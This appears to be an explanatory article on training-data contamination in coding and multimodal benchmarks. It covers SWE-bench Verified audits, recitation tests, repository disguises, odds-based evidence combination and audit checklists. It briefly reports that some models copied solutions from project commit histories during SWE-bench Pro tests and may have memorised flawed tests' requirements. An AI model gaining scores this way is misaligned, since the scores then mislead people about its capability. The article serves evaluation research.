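An auditor can't tell from the dates which tasks a model trained on. The auditor also can't run a time-split evaluation of these models within the benchmark, because it has no tasks from after the models' training cutoffs.

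### What the models recited

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested models for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 was given the description, gold patch and tests, and prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It could vary its prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated the contamination in each reply from "none" to "strong". For cases rated "strong", another judge checked whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much. People reviewed the examples chosen for publication.

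The three published examples were therefore picked from about 1,500 model-task pairs. OpenAI doesn't say how many pairs its judge rated as strong.

GPT-5.2 received a task number and a hint that Django, a web framework, should not query its database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and produced the two lines that the gold patch adds. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the method, where they would reject valid logins on sites that pass the username under another name, such as "email". The hint also included much of the fix, so a programmer who knew Django might have written the same two lines.

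Claude Opus 4.5 recited, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. This is good evidence that it had trained on the file containing them. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. The model would also have received them with the task.

Gemini 3 Flash provides the best evidence of the three. Given only the task number, it described the problem, that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and gave the gold patch with the correct line numbers. The fix is short and fairly standard once one knows the problem, but the problem can't be guessed from the task number. However, the fix has the same number on GitHub, so the model may have learned about the problem and the fix there rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

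### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

The two reasons were contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description.

Such flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. A model that has memorized the fix can reproduce the required name, while one that solves the problem independently may choose another name and fail. In another task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the statement that Django had added it in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes, even if the gold patch was not in its training data.

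The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The models' recitations are evidence that particular texts were in their training data, but they don't show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

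### How large was the effect?

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and had people judge whether the model supplied details it had not yet been shown. Every model supplied such details for more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the gold patch or tests for more than 18%.

The first figure includes file names, which a model can often guess from the issue. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

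Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories. They renamed files, functions and other parts of the code consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues and reordered or rewrote some of the code without changing what it did.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
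| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. The models evidently benefited from knowing the projects, but that doesn't mean they remembered the fixes, since renaming everything in Django would also slow down a programmer who had used it for years.

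To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation only weakly, because a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic instead used a Claude-based auditor to estimate the probability that each model's patch was memorised. The auditor compared the patches with the gold patches, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then dropped every task on which any of the models seemed to have memorised the answer. At the auditor's main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's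 lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On the full SWE-bench Verified, the two had scored 93.9% and 80.8%.

Copied patches therefore probably don't explain most of the improvement between the two models. But the filter can miss a model that has memorized where the bug is and writes its own fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which compares solutions with reference patches on a different coding benchmark, acknowledges that low similarity does not rule out contamination.

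A copied patch doesn't prove that contamination raised the score. Anthropic reports that on one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution before reproducing the gold patch's exact helper functions.

Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it failed about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible because of flawed tests. It may have remembered what the tests required, or the tasks may be easier than the reviewers thought. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

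### Replies, and the trouble with the replacement

The Decoder suggested a strategic motive for OpenAI's announcement, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. That is speculation, and it wouldn't change what the models recited. Epoch AI still publishes results for the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's version of the test deletes the repository history that follows the issue, so that a model can't look up the human solution there.

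OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In February, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. By the time of a second audit, scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes that audit, which found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026.

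The withdrawal was about faulty tasks rather than contamination. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the test.

### Combining evidence by odds

To combine evidence, an auditor can start with a probability that the training data included an available text, and then update it with each result. The calculation uses the odds of inclusion:

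new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if included / chance of the result if not included).

Suppose the starting probability is 30%. That is close to the 28% of MMLU questions that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The other numbers in this table are invented:

| Result | Chance if included | Chance if not included | Odds multiplied by | New probability of inclusion |
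|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership test positive | 10% | 5% | 2 | 46% |
| Membership test negative | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |
| Model recites a long, distinctive solution | 5% | 0.0001% | 50,000 | 99.995% |
| Model does not recite it | 95% | Almost 100% | 0.95 | 29% |

The positive membership test only doubles the odds of inclusion, so inclusion is still slightly less likely than not. The recital makes inclusion almost certain, even though only one in twenty included texts would be recited. A negative result from either test barely changes the odds.

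The starting probability also matters. For a project as widely copied as Django, it should be far above 30%. At 90%, a positive membership test would raise it only to about 95%.

The factor of 50,000 assumes that a false recital could occur only by coincidence. But the auditor's prompt may have revealed the text, or the model may have looked it up. If the chance of either is 1 in 1,000, the factor falls to 50 and the new probability to about 96%.

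Short or predictable solutions are even weaker evidence. Suppose a model that had seen the Django login fix would write GPT-5.2's two lines 80% of the time, and one that hadn't would write them 20% of the time. Seeing those lines would then only quadruple the odds that GPT-5.2 had seen the fix.

### Testing recall fairly

A comparison text helps show how much of what a model recites is predictable. For *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses based on hospital records, researchers cut radiology reports off halfway through the findings and asked models to continue them. They compared each continuation with the real ending and with another report chosen at random. Continuations from two proprietary models shared a few runs of ten words or word pieces with the real endings and none with the random reports. The longest run was only twelve words or word pieces, which could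 still be standard medical phrasing.

A model that fails to recite a benchmark question may not have attempted to. In *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, researchers gave three models the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest. The models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. An auditor should therefore count refusals and unrelated answers separately from incorrect attempts to continue the question.

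### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying several factors together works only if the results are independent once we know whether the text was in the training data. The average loss and Min-K% use the same token probabilities, so two positive results that would each double the odds do not quadruple them together. Similarly, if a model recites code from ten Django tasks, much of that evidence may reflect the single fact that it trained on Django's repository.

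Dates can cause the same error less visibly. Suppose an auditor measures the 5% false-positive rate on texts from after the cutoff, because the model cannot have seen them. But the test responds to age, and flags 10% of older texts whether or not the model has seen them. For an older text, the correct factor is then 10%/10% = 1, so the probability of inclusion stays at 30%. Doubling the odds would count the text's age twice, because the auditor had already used it to establish that the text was available.

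### An order of work for an outside auditor

No standard procedure exists, but it makes sense to begin with cheap checks that can settle a case early:

1. Record the model version, the range of possible end dates for its training data, and what it could look up during the test.
2. Date each question and solution separately. If an item's earliest possible date falls after the last data collection, check only for older equivalents.
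3. Turn off web access and ask for long, distinctive parts of the solutions. Choose the items at random, reveal as little as possible, and try the same prompts on comparable texts that the model can't have seen.
4. Test for canary strings or planted answers if the benchmark has them, and for the published question order if it is arbitrary. Use other membership tests only with a comparable set of unseen texts.
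5. Estimate the effect on the score by comparing old items with new ones of similar difficulty, and with altered versions of the old ones.
6. Combine the results without counting related evidence twice. Report every test, including those that found nothing, and the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

### An order of work for a developer

A developer can search the training data instead of inferring what was in it. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as additional evidence. The developer's work could go as follows:

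1. **Search before training.** Look for questions, solutions and canary strings separately, in both pretraining and post-training data, and remove the matches.
2. **Search again afterwards.** Anthropic had filtered out images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It later found that most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the training data as text.
3. **Measure the effect.** Anthropic altered 100 CharXiv items, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably added little. The altered items may have been slightly easier, however.
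4. **Drop the benchmark if the effect can't be measured.** Anthropic found many images from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, in its training data. It could not write enough comparable new versions, so it left the score out of its report.
5. **Publish the search.** State which data the search covered, what counted as a match, how many items matched, and when the last data came in. Outside auditors can then use that date as the end of the training data.
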